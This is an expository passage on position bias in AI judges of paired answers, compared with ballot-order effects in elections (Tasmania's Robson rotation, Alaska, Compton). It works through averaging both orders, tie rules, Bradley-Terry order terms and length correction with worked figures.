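Random order thus removes systematic favouritism from an average over many comparisons, though it also pulls the win rates of unequal systems towards 50%. It does not make any single verdict less dependent on order. The judge receives the same prompt whether a coin or a person chose the order, so swapping the responses would still change the same verdicts.

Verdicts that change with the order are common. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges kept the same verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. Order decided the choice on 40% of the items in the median run, and on 84% in the most extreme one. If the evaluator had set the order by coin toss, the winner on those items would have been random. Order matters even when one option is known to be better. In *Tampered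 ML*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs.

If position bias is strong enough, random order can still leave few verdicts that reflect quality. *Who Judges Matters* estimates that about 88% of the choices made by one of its judges, Gemma, followed the first position. With random order, those choices would favour neither system, but they would also give no information about which was better. The evaluator would have to estimate the difference in quality from the few remaining verdicts.

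How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. A leaderboard averages thousands of them, so the effects of order can cancel out. They can't if a developer asks a judge just once which of two answers to send to a user. The answer shown second had a fair chance of coming first, like a California council candidate who lost the draw for ballot order, but it may still have been rejected only because of its position.

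## Rotation and judging in both orders

Rotation puts each option in every position equally often, while a coin toss only gives each one an equal chance of a favorable position. On a ballot, how well rotation works depends on how finely officials mix the orders among voters.

Ohio and New York City rotate names by precinct, and California and Alaska rotate them by much larger districts. Either way, a candidate may happen to be listed first in areas where they are already popular. The Australian state of Tasmania changes the order from one printed ballot to the next. Two people in the same queue can receive different versions, so each order reaches much the same mix of voters.

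### Robson rotation and the donkey vote

Tasmanian voters number the candidates in order of preference. When officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes, they pass each of that candidate's ballots to the next name the voter numbered. Some voters number the names from top to bottom, which Australians call a donkey vote. If every ballot lists the names in the same order, all these votes go to the same candidate.

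Neil Robson, a member of the state parliament, promoted a remedy that became law in 1979. *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania* (Hawkey, 2008) explains that officials print as many versions of the ballot as there are candidates in a column. These are the five versions for five candidates.

| Position | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
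| 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| 2 | B | D | A | E | C |
| 3 | C | A | E | B | D |
| 4 | D | E | B | C | A |
| 5 | E | C | D | A | B |

Robson's table puts each candidate in each position once. Cyclic rotation, California's method of moving the top name to the bottom each time, does too. But cyclic rotation would print B directly below A on four of the five versions, while Robson's table does so on only two.

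Hawkey also reports how often Tasmanians number candidates in a line. In the table, a circular vote starts at a chosen candidate, runs down the column and continues from the top. A partly straight vote starts with a few apparently careful choices and then fills the remaining boxes in a line.

| Ballots examined | Straight down | Straight up | Circular | Partly straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Assembly, 2006, within a party's column | 8.3% | Very few | 5.2% | Not reported |
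| Legislative Council, one district, 2007 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Two local councils, 2002 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

The House of Assembly figure is higher partly because those voters may have chosen a party's column and then had no preference among its candidates. On a ballot with a single column, a straight line suggests no preference at all, and such votes were rare. Hawkey concluded that single-column elections had little need for extra versions. The partly straight votes weaken that conclusion, because order decided some of the later preferences on up to about a quarter of the ballots, and those preferences matter once the count reaches them.

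### Who stands below whom

Robson's versions share out first preferences evenly, but the shares can become uneven once a candidate leaves the count. If officials exclude B, the straight-down votes from version 2 pass to D, the next name on that version. D then has the straight-down votes from two versions, while A, C and E each have those from one.

The same thing happens when only two candidates remain. With five versions, one of the two must be listed above the other on at least three. In Robson's table every pair splits three to two, so the candidate listed higher more often gains an extra fifth of the straight-down votes. At Tasmania's rate of 8.3%, that is about 1.7% of the party's ballots, if all of them are still in the count. Cyclic rotation would be worse, since A would be above B on four versions and below on one.

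In a sample of the Australian Capital Territory's 1998 ballots, 22.6% of votes ran straight down a column, and the territory's electoral commission concluded that such votes had helped to elect two members. In one district, only 110 votes separated the last three Labor candidates.

The complete solution is full permutation, which uses every possible order equally often. Five candidates need 120 versions, seven need 5,040 and eight need 40,320. Hawkey warns that printing so many would take longer and risk mistakes, and that each bundle of 100 ballots would still need a fair mix of orders. The Capital Territory instead chose 60 versions for five candidates and 420 for seven. There are 60 ways to fill the top three places from five names, so each possible top three appears on one version.

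Tasmanian officials had a cheaper option, which was to print a second copy of each existing version with the same name on top and the other names reversed. Each candidate in any pair would then appear above the other equally often, but the order among three candidates would not be balanced. If A, B and C remain, B is the highest of them on four of the ten versions, and A and C on three each. Some ballots also stay with candidates who have already won a seat, which can upset the balance even between two remaining candidates.

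The Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Robson rotation discussion paper* includes responses from Robson himself, who saw little advantage in any change, and from the election analyst Antony Green, who called doubling the number of ballot versions the most practical option. According to ECANZ's *Proportional Representation*, a guide to Australian voting systems, the House of Assembly now uses twice as many versions as there are candidates in a column, while local councils still use the original number.

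### Two candidates named Dan Sullivan

The two Dan Sullivans in Alaska's 2026 US Senate race show another way neighbours can matter. Both were Republicans in a field of four under ranked-choice voting (Stoddard, *Alaska's 2026 Senate race*, 2026). One was the sitting senator, and the other was a retired teacher who had come third in the August primary with about 3,600 votes (Roll Call, *Senate ballot in Alaska will feature two Dan Sullivans*, 2026).

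For the primary, the state listed the two Dan Sullivans as Dan S. Sullivan, labeled as the incumbent, and Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., with no party. No other candidate in any race had an incumbent label on the sample ballot (Sabbatini, 2026, *Updated sample ballot maintains extraordinary listings for two Dan Sulivans*).

Alaska law requires the alphabetical list of candidates to rotate from district to district, according to Justia's *2023 Alaska Statutes* (2023). With four candidates, two names next to each other on the alphabetical list stay side by side in three of the four orders. In the remaining order, one is at the top and the other at the bottom.

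If "Dan S." comes before "Daniel J." in the state's alphabetical order, this rule would list the senator above the other Dan Sullivan in 30 of the 40 districts and below him in ten. Voters who marked the first Dan Sullivan on the list would choose the senator in three-quarters of the districts, even though each man appeared in every position equally often. Full permutation would put each above the other half the time.

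It is less clear whether the names should be listed apart. A voter who sees them side by side may mark the wrong line, but is also more likely to notice that there are two and read the labels. Ranked-choice voting limits the harm from a mistake if the voter ranks both men, because the vote can pass to the right Sullivan if the wrong one is eliminated.

### Patterns that survive random order

Even full permutation does not stop people from voting in patterns. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) studied ballots printed as a grid, with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. A voter can fill in a diagonal line, a zigzag or some other shape without considering the names. Atsusaka calls this "pattern ranking", and the donkey vote is its simplest form.

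Before the November 2022 elections, Atsusaka surveyed 354 people in Alaska and 258 in Oakland, California, listing the candidates in fully random order. A candidate's particular position made little difference. Of 264 estimated effects, 91% were not statistically significant, and the rest showed almost no consistent pattern.

But the straight diagonal appeared on the Alaska ballots much more often than preference alone would explain. There are 24 ways to rank four candidates, and each makes a different shape on the ballot. If the candidates are listed in random order and people rank by preference alone, each shape should appear equally often, however popular the candidates are.

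The survey also asked each person to rank the same candidates twice, with a new random order each time. In the two Alaska contests, 31% and 37% of respondents produced the same shape both times, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Online respondents may take less care than voters, so these figures probably overstate the problem in real elections.

Atsusaka used Alaska's rotation of ballot order in the 2022 Senate race to estimate donkey voting in an actual election. If a district's ballot lists B, C, D, A, donkey voters there rank the candidates in that order, so that ranking should be more common there than in districts with other ballot orders. Among voters who ranked all four candidates, the differences for the four orders ranged from 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. These are rough estimates, because districts also differ in which rankings their voters honestly prefer.

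Atsusaka concludes that pattern ranking can affect results even under fully random order, but the effect is limited. Suppose 3% of ballots follow a pattern and a candidate has 50.5% of the first choices on the rest. If the patterned ballots divide equally among four candidates, her total falls to 49.7%, so she no longer wins on the first count. She should still win after later counts, because the patterned ballots don't favour any of her rivals.

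Rotation and random order spread patterned votes roughly evenly between candidates, but those votes still contain no information about which candidate is preferred. They can change the winner if they happen to divide unevenly. In a two-candidate race with 3,000 such votes, the typical difference would be about 55 votes, enough to matter only in an extremely close contest.

### What averaging does to a judge's verdicts

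Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders is rotation applied to two answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* credits this method to 2023 work by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues.

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to average them:

A's average win rate = ½ × [P(A wins when first) + P(A wins when second)]

Suppose A is better than B by 1 in log-odds, so it should win 73% of the time. The table shows what happens when judges with different order terms compare them.

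| Example | Order term | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Ten-point ballot effect | 0.20 | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual answers | 1.42 | 92% | 40% | 66% |
| Invented judge | 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, news summaries | −4.70 | 2% | 99.7% | 51% |

The average falls because A loses more percentage points by going second than it gains by going first. With an order term of 1.42, going first raises A's chance of winning by 19 points and going second lowers it by 33. A was already likely to win, so its chance had less room to rise than to fall.

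A still wins more than half the time in every row, because each answer comes first once and A is more likely than B to win from first position. A's log-odds of winning when it comes first are 1 + *b*, while B's are −1 + *b*, which is lower whatever the order term *b* is.

The margin, however, now depends on the judge as well as the answers. If one system beats a baseline 66% of the time under one judge, and another system beats it 73% of the time under a different judge, the two systems may be equally good. On the Elo scale, a true lead of 174 points would be measured as 113 with an order term of 1.42 and as 35 with an order term of 3. Evaluators therefore can't compare win rates from different judges directly, even if every judge saw both orders. They can recover the margin by fitting an order term instead of averaging.

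A smaller margin also takes more comparisons to detect. With an order term of 3, it takes about six and a half times as many comparisons as with no order effect to be equally sure that A is ahead. This assumes that the verdicts are independent and that the two orders are used exactly equally often.

### How many orders a longer list needs

Evaluators who show a judge more than two options must choose, as Tasmania did, between using a few orders and using all of them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested this choice with rubrics, which describe what an answer must do to earn each score. The judge read one answer and picked a score from 1 to 5, so the five descriptions were like candidates on a ballot.

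The researchers used six open-weight models and arranged the five scores in ten orders, five from a cyclic rotation and five from the same rotation in reverse. Like Tasmania's doubled set, this puts each option above every other equally often. A model without position bias would therefore pick each position 20% of the time. Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 25% to 31% of the time, depending on the dataset, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 23% to 28% of the time.

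They then compared each judge's average scores with human ratings on two datasets. Averaging over three orders, whether random or balanced, gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten orders, and five gave about 85%. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8%, so most of the benefit came from changing the order rather than asking more often.

Balancing the orders improved agreement with humans mainly when the judge already had a strong position bias. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with human ratings rose by about 0.08 on both datasets. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, it rose by about 0.02. Across the six judges and two datasets, ten balanced orders did detectably better than one repeated order in eight of 12 cases and never did detectably worse.

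The choice of a single best answer was much less stable. When the researchers ranked four answers to each prompt, the balanced orders and the fixed order produced different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores often tie and averages of ten scores rarely do. The figures also don't show whether the new choices were better.

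Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left 99% of the bias in place. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale removed about a third of it. Rotation corrects bias only in the list that the evaluator rotates. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence and relevance, moving one criterion within the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points out of 5.

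### When the better answer loses

Averaging preserves the winner if both answers gain equally from going first. If they don't, the better answer can lose. Let *d* be A's true lead over B in log-odds, *a* the amount A gains from being first and *b* the amount B gains from being first. Then:

A first: log-odds(A beats B) = *d* + *a*

B first: log-odds(A beats B) = *d* − *b*

Average of the two = *d* + (*a* − *b*) / 2

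Averaging A's lead over B across both orders gives the true lead if the two answers gain equally from going first. If A gains more, half of the difference stays in the average and looks like quality. A worse answer wins when its gain from going first exceeds the better answer's gain by more than twice the better answer's true lead.

Suppose a judge picks A 77% of the time when A comes first and 31% of the time when B comes first. These rates are 1.2 and −0.8 in log-odds. The two percentages average 54%, so A wins. The table gives three explanations that fit these results exactly.

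| Explanation | A's true lead, *d* | A's gain, *a* | B's gain, *b* | Log-odds, A first | Log-odds, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better, but A gains more | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| A is better, and both gain equally | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| A is much better, but B gains more | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

If the first explanation is true, a judge with no order effect would prefer B 57% of the time. But the verdicts can't show which explanation is true, because two observed values can't determine three unknowns. Even a million runs would only measure 1.2 and −0.8 more precisely. To choose between the explanations, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a known correct answer, or an assumption about how the gains are related.

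Ballots have the same problem. Perfect rotation would not have helped California candidates equally, because non-white candidates gained more from first place than white ones. In Tasmania, stronger candidates received up to three times as many straight-down votes as weaker ones, although each headed the column equally often. Hawkey infers that some of these voters really preferred the candidate at the top and then numbered the rest in a line. But a familiar name at the top might also attract more of the voters who have no preference. We can't tell from rotated ballots whether the extra votes came from real preference or from an unequal benefit of position.

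### Calling a reversed verdict a tie

Instead of averaging, an evaluator can declare a winner only if the same answer wins in both orders, and call every other pair a tie. The effect of this rule depends on what happens to the ties, so it may be less cautious than it seems.

In the next table, A again has a true lead of 1. The calculation assumes that the two verdicts are independent and every pair has the same quality gap.

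| Order term | A wins both | B wins both | Reversed verdict | A's win rate, ties as half a win | A's win rate, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 7% | 39% | 73% | 88% |
| 1.42 | 36% | 5% | 59% | 66% | 88% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 87% | 55% | 88% |

Counting a tie as half a win gives the same result as averaging. A pair that A wins once and loses once adds half a win to A's total under either rule, so the tie rule doesn't restore the lost margin.

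If the evaluator leaves out ties, the order term disappears from the win rate. The odds that A wins both orders rather than B are *e* to the power of (1 + *b*) + (1 − *b*), which is always *e*². But a strong order effect leaves few pairs to count, and in real data, where some gaps are wider than others, those will mostly be the easy cases. Leaving out ties also doesn't remove the bias when A and B gain unequally from their position, because the exponent then becomes 2*d* + *a* − *b*.

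A reversed verdict is poor evidence that two answers are equally good. In the first row, the judge has no order effect and A is clearly better, yet 39% of pairs produce a reversal by chance. With an order term of 3, the same difference in quality produces a reversal 87% of the time. Anyone who treated these reversals as ties would conclude that A and B were nearly always equally good.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied the drawbacks of such ties in a related setting, where ties came from judges answering "Tie" rather than from reversed verdicts. To stop judges from favouring answers merely for displaying citations, they wrote five prompts with increasingly strict instructions to ignore the citations. The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

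They distinguish three kinds of tie. A tie is correct if two answers have the same content and only one displays citations. It may be reasonable if the difference is so small that people also call it a tie. But it loses information if people can see that one answer is better.

To test for lost information, Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs of answers that all reached the right conclusion. In each pair, one answer included citations but omitted or weakened a step in the reasoning. Two people compared the answers independently, and both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred the complete answer.

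| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Correctness-first prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 79% | 15% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The ties in the last column are less concerning because the strictest prompt told judges to declare a tie if both final answers were correct, even if one had better reasoning. The ties in the middle column are more worrying because that prompt let judges use the completeness of the reasoning to separate two correct answers. More than a fifth of Claude's and DeepSeek's verdicts were still ties, and the human annotators had seldom called those pairs ties.

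The judges could detect the difference when the answers were presented in another form. Zhao and colleagues had a model first list the facts, reasoning steps and omissions in each answer, leaving out the citations, and then compare the lists. With this method, the three judges preferred the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, but it cost more than five times as much as a single judgment. The first step also recorded missing support, so it may have done part of the judging.

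The study also found an order effect that a simple test would miss. When comparing two identical answers without citations, Claude declared a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek in all 400. But when only one answer displayed citations, their verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that citations trigger the order effect. The test doesn't fully establish this, because a judge can easily recognise identical texts as a tie but might still favour a position when two answers without citations differ in wording.

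When an order effect depends on citations, being first may also help one answer more than the other. If an answer with citations gained 0.8 in log-odds from being first and a plain answer gained nothing, averaging the log-odds from both orders would add 0.4 to the cited answer's apparent lead. Counting reversed verdicts as ties would not remove this advantage, because the cited answer would still win in both orders more often than its quality warranted.

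## Statistical adjustment: subtracting the order effect

In June 2001, Compton, California, held a runoff election for mayor. Eric Perrodin, whose name came first on the ballot, beat the incumbent, Omar Bradley, by 5,472 votes to 5,191. Bradley contested the result, and in February 2002 a trial judge, Judith Chirlin, moved 306 of Perrodin's votes to Bradley and declared Bradley mayor. She had found that the city clerk used the wrong random alphabet, and that the right one would have put Bradley first.

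The number came from Jon Krosnick, a co-author of the Ohio study, who testified as an expert. He found that Perrodin had probably gained at least 306 votes from being listed first (Carroll, 2002, *Ex-Mayor of Compton Likely Will Appeal Ousting*). Bradley took office, but an appeal court suspended the ruling about two weeks later. According to the Daily Journal's *Panel Stays Judge's Decision to Undo Compton Mayoral Election*, election law experts had widely thought the ruling vulnerable because it relied on a disputed theory. The court reversed the ruling in March 2003.

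### Why the votes went back

The court ruled on legal grounds that would have applied even if Krosnick's estimate had been perfect. In *Bradley v. Perrodin*, Ortega (2003) held that the clerk had made no mistake in the mayoral race. A runoff is the second round of the same election, and no new candidates could enter it, so the alphabet drawn for the first round still applied.

The clerk had made a mistake in a city council race on the same ballot, listing Leslie Irving above Melanie Andrews even though both alphabets put A before I. Irving won by 5,414 votes to 4,863. Chirlin moved 295 of Irving's votes to Andrews, which made Andrews the winner by 39. Ortega held that California law does not let a loser contest an election over an honest clerical mistake about name order. A court can discard illegal votes, but a vote is legal whatever the voter's reason for casting it, so moving the 295 votes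 would disenfranchise 295 people. Irving still lost her seat because she had committed election offences, but the seat became vacant instead of going to Andrews.

A separate, statistical objection is that Krosnick's estimate rested on Ohio's 1992 elections, where he said candidates listed first received 3.32% more votes on average. Ortega noted that nobody presented direct evidence that the order had changed any vote in Compton. The election couldn't provide such evidence because every voter saw the same order.

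Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough*, argue that courts should not reallocate votes based on such an average. Alvarez and Hasen had worked for the city of Compton in the case. Their main evidence is their own analysis of California's 1998 election, but they also note that the Ohio results varied widely between counties. Order had a statistically significant effect in 72.2% of contests in Franklin County, 31.3% in Cuyahoga and 20.0% in Hamilton, and a few of those effects favoured the candidate listed last. Compton could have resembled any of the three. In Ohio, the effect tended to be larger in contests without party labels and smaller in contests with an incumbent, and Compton's mayoral race had no party labels but did have an incumbent.

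The choice of average could also change the winner. The table applies three figures to the Compton votes: Miller and Krosnick's published average of 2.5%, the 2.87% that corresponds to the votes Chirlin moved, and the 3.32% from Krosnick's testimony. It treats each as the gap between a candidate's share when listed first and when listed second. "Rotated" means half the voters see each order.

| Assumed gap | Mayor, Bradley first | Mayor, rotated | Council, Andrews first | Council, rotated |
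|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Bradley by 252 | Perrodin by 14 | Irving by 37 | Irving by 294 |
| 2.87% | Bradley by 331 | Bradley by 25 | Andrews by 39 | Irving by 256 |
| 3.32% | Bradley by 427 | Bradley by 73 | Andrews by 131 | Irving by 210 |

With the published average, Irving would have kept her lead even if Andrews had been listed first. Chirlin's calculation also removed Perrodin's advantage and gave the same advantage to Bradley, because the ballot she thought the law required listed him first.

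Someone can believe that ballot order decided an election and still prefer preventing the problem to correcting the result. In *Ballot order effects in the news* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that being listed first gave a candidate 5% in Florida's 2018 race for governor, since few voters were still undecided. He thought an effect of 0.4% was plausible and enough to swing the race. He proposed rotating or randomizing the names, which he considered cheap and easy.

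### Correcting a judge with its own verdicts

The same AI judge can compare the same two answers in both orders, so researchers can estimate the order effect from the comparisons that need correcting, without relying on an average from other contests, such as Ohio's elections. Adjusting the total also doesn't take away anyone's vote, as it would in an election.

The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model with an order term. Davidson and Beaver's 1977 version multiplies the odds by a constant that depends on which option comes first. On the log-odds scale, multiplying becomes adding, which gives the form used in *DIAL*:

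A first: log-odds(A beats B) = *s*(A) − *s*(B) + *b*

B first: log-odds(A beats B) = *s*(A) − *s*(B) − *b*

DIAL gives each judge its own order term *b* and its own quality scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6's order term on factual answers is 1.42, which multiplies the odds that it picks the first answer by about four.

Suppose a judge prefers A 90% of the time when A is first and 40% of the time when A is second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Adding the two equations cancels *b*, and subtracting them cancels the quality scores:

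A's lead = (2.20 − 0.41) / 2 ≈ 0.90

order term = (2.20 + 0.41) / 2 ≈ 1.30

A lead of 0.90 corresponds to a win rate of 71%, compared with 65% from averaging 90% and 40%. On the Elo scale, A leads by 156 points after the correction and by 108 using the plain average. A's odds are 9 to 1 in one order and 2 to 3 in the other, and their geometric mean, the square root of 9 × ⅔, is 2.45 to 1, which is the same 71% win rate.

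The corrected win rate of 71% is a prediction of how often the judge would choose A if order had no effect. It can be very uncertain with few runs. With ten runs in each order, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 89%, and with 100 runs in each order, from about 63% to 78%.

Many judges give the same verdict every time they see a prompt. If A always wins when first and never when second, the log-odds are infinite and the calculation breaks down. Evaluators therefore fit the model to many pairs at once, estimating the order term from close and easy comparisons together. Repeated verdicts on one pair also tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent overstates certainty. *DIAL* therefore groups all of a judge's verdicts on the same pair when it calculates confidence intervals. In its simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the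 time.

### What one order can't tell

If A had always come first, we would have only the 90% result, and many combinations of quality and order effect would fit it equally well.

| A's lead | Order term | A's win rate with no order effect | A's win rate when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 71% | 40% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 50% | 10% |
| −1.0 | 3.2 | 27% | 1.5% |

More runs in the same order would measure the 90% more precisely without ruling out any row. The only observable difference between the rows is in the last column, and seeing it requires swapping the order. *BayesJudge* proves this for a model that also allows ties, and shows that the chance of a tie cancels out of the calculation. In its simulations, the estimated position bias stayed far from the true value when the model used one order and became more accurate when it used both.

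The researchers also tested what happens if the model ignores position bias. They simulated two LLM judges, one of them biased, and two human raters who made different kinds of errors. Without the order term, the model typically gave the verdicts on a new comparison a probability about 41% lower. Ignoring the human raters' errors lowered that probability by less than 3%. That difference depends on how biased the simulated judge was, so it doesn't show how much an order term would help with real judges.

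Forcing a judge to choose also hides how often it would have declared a tie. Suppose a judge that can't declare ties picks A in 60% of runs. If allowed to, it might have called none of the runs ties, or half of them. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices can't distinguish these cases. In its simulation, the estimated chance of a tie was still about ten percentage points too low after 1,000 comparisons. Swapping the answers wouldn't help, because the judge couldn't declare a tie in either order.

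### When not every pair needs a swap

An evaluator who has already collected thousands of verdicts in one order may not have to repeat them all, because a loop of comparisons can reveal the order term, as explained earlier. Surprisingly, this works even if the answers always appear in alphabetical order. Suppose a judge's log-odds for the first answer are:

A before B: *s*(A) − *s*(B) + *b* = 1.5

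B before C: *s*(B) − *s*(C) + *b* = 1.2

A before C: *s*(A) − *s*(C) + *b* = 1.9

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third cancels every quality score and leaves *b* = 0.8, so A leads B by 0.7 and B leads C by 0.4.

The method can't separate the order effect from the reference answer's quality if the same reference answer always comes first and a tested system's answer second, as in the leaderboard study described earlier. Raising the reference answer's quality score by 1 and lowering the order term by 1 leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Adding more reference answers doesn't help if they all come first and never face each other, because raising all their scores by 1 has the same effect. Researchers can still rank the tested systems against each other, assuming the order effect is the same for all of them, but can't tell whether any of them beats the reference.

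*DIAL* proves that the evaluator needs only comparisons that link all the answers, directly or through other answers, and include a loop in which the order terms don't cancel. Comparing a single pair in both orders can supply the loop, but every correction then relies on that pair, so any error in the order term estimated from it affects the whole comparison with the reference.

If several judges have similar preferences, data from some can also improve the estimates for others. DIAL uses a few shared patterns to describe all the judges' quality scores. Once those patterns have been estimated from judges with enough data, a judge with too few comparisons to estimate every score separately needs only enough to estimate how strongly it follows each pattern. The results can be misleading if that judge's preferences are unlike those of the others.

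Balancing the two orders still matters when the order term has been estimated. For the judge that picks A 90% of the time when A is first and 40% when it is second, the standard error of A's lead is 0.09 with 500 comparisons in each order, but 0.15 with 950 in one order and 50 in the other. With the uneven split, the evaluator would need about three times as many comparisons to reach the same precision, because having only 50 comparisons in one order limits the precision of the whole estimate.

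### Why averaging first causes trouble

An evaluator with verdicts from both orders might average them for each pair and then fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The averages generally don't follow that model, even though they favour neither position.

In the ordinary model, leads must add up. If A leads B by 1 in log-odds and B leads C by 1, A must lead C by 2. As the previous section showed, averaging percentages shrinks each lead. It also shrinks large and small leads by different proportions. The table shows the result for three order terms, with A one unit better than B and B one unit better than C.

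| Order term | Average win rate, A over B and B over C | A over C, as the ordinary model implies | A over C, actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 1.42 | 65.7% | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 55.1% | 60.0% | 63.1% |

In the last row, no set of quality scores can produce both 55.1% and 63.1%, so the fitted model must get at least one of them wrong. *DIAL* proves that this happens for almost any set of scores whenever the order term isn't zero and three answers have all been compared with each other. The error can be small, as the middle row shows. For a ranking from one judge with balanced orders, the shrinkage acts much like a change of scale and may do little harm.

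Fitting the order term before combining any results avoids the problem, because the results from the two orders are then averaged on the log-odds scale, where leads are additive.

### How DIAL handled unbalanced orders

*DIAL* first tested the correction on simulated judges whose true order terms were known. Four judges compared ten items, and in each pair the same item came first 75% of the time. With 20,000 verdicts, the typical error in the estimated order terms was 0.04, compared with 0.68 for methods that assumed no order effect. These judges followed the fitted model exactly. In a harder test, each judge's preferences also varied randomly from pair to pair in ways the model didn't include. The typical error was then 0.37 with 400 verdicts and 0.11 with 12,800.

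For a test on real data, the researchers used verdicts from the five judges most sensitive to order. The verdicts covered Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, another collection of answer pairs with human preferences. The researchers compared three situations: balanced orders, an almost fixed order with 5% of comparisons swapped, and the same fixed order plus eight artificial judges that chose by position alone. They then measured how well each method predicted human choices it had not seen.

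A simple method that pooled all the verdicts and ignored order did much worse when the order was almost fixed, and worse still with the artificial judges. A version of DIAL without the order term also did worse with those judges. The full version remained stable on all three collections. The test was demanding because it used the most order-sensitive judges, so the benefit for a typical judge would be smaller.

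The researchers left out ties, which made up 6.6% of verdicts on Chatbot Arena and 11.1% on PandaLM. They got similar results when they counted ties as half wins. They also dropped one judge that called more than half of its comparisons ties. If a judge declares ties more often in one order than in the other, leaving out ties discards some evidence of position bias.

A corrected score shows what the judge prefers, but people may prefer something else. DIAL therefore has a second stage that uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared ranking. In simulations with 200 human comparisons or fewer, this raised Kendall's tau with the true ranking to 0.98, from 0.75 with human comparisons alone. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair. But in those simulations people and judges agreed on the true ranking. When the researchers made human preferences differ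 from the judges' consensus, the version that always relied on the consensus stopped improving, however many human comparisons it received. A version that gave more weight to human data as it accumulated did better, though it couldn't fully represent the difference either.

### Why the same method fails for length

If evaluators can subtract a preference for the first answer, it seems natural to subtract a preference for longer answers in the same way. They could add a length term, *c*, to the model:

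log-odds(first wins) = *s*(first) − *s*(second) + *c* × [length(first) − length(second)] + *b*

Jian Xu and colleagues prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons can determine *b* but not *c*, because an answer's position can vary between prompts but its length can't. Suppose every answer is either long or short, and we add 1 to the quality score of every long answer while lowering *c* by 1. The predicted verdicts stay the same, so we can't tell from the data whether the judge favors long answers because they are better or because they are long.

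The researchers checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They tried different values of *c*, let the quality scores adjust, and measured how well each version fitted the data. The fit was exactly the same for every value, even after they collected 26 times as many comparisons.

Software may still report a length effect. A Bayesian model, for example, starts with assumptions called priors, which typically treat answer quality and length as unrelated. If longer answers win more often, the model then attributes the pattern to bias. The verdicts can't show whether quality and length are unrelated.

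In the fifteen-judge experiment on factual answers, the assumption was true by design because the researchers had added empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to some answers at random. They measured recall, the share of the five fully correct answers that appeared in the judge's top five. For five competent judges that favored elaborate wording, recall averaged 0.61 without correction and 0.85 with it. Judging each pair in both orders and taking a majority vote, called swap voting, left recall at 0.61. Swapping therefore left the preference for elaborate wording in place, but this result doesn't show that it fails against position bias, because the uncorrected ranking already used both orders.

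The correction made results worse where longer answers really were better. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, it reduced recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the benefit shrank as the correlation between quality and length grew, and became a loss at a correlation of about 0.45. That turning point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the settings, so 0.45 is not a general rule.

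### Two ways to separate length from quality

One remedy is to collect some trusted labels, either from people or from a much stronger judge. The evaluator fits the model with and without the length correction, and keeps the correction only if the corrected model matches the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 60 sets of answers, including some where elaborate wording was misleading, so the correction should be on, and others where it was a real sign of quality, so the correction should be off.

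| Trusted labels | Correction on when it should be | Wrongly on, out of 6,000 decisions | Recall when wording was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 0.74 |

The rule rarely turned on a harmful correction, but it often failed to turn on a useful one. Always correcting in the misleading cases would have given a recall of 0.85. The zeros are weaker evidence than 6,000 independent decisions would provide, because the decisions reused the same 60 sets. With 60 independent sets and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about 14 cents, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation. An evaluator who reuses the same answers pays for the labels only once.

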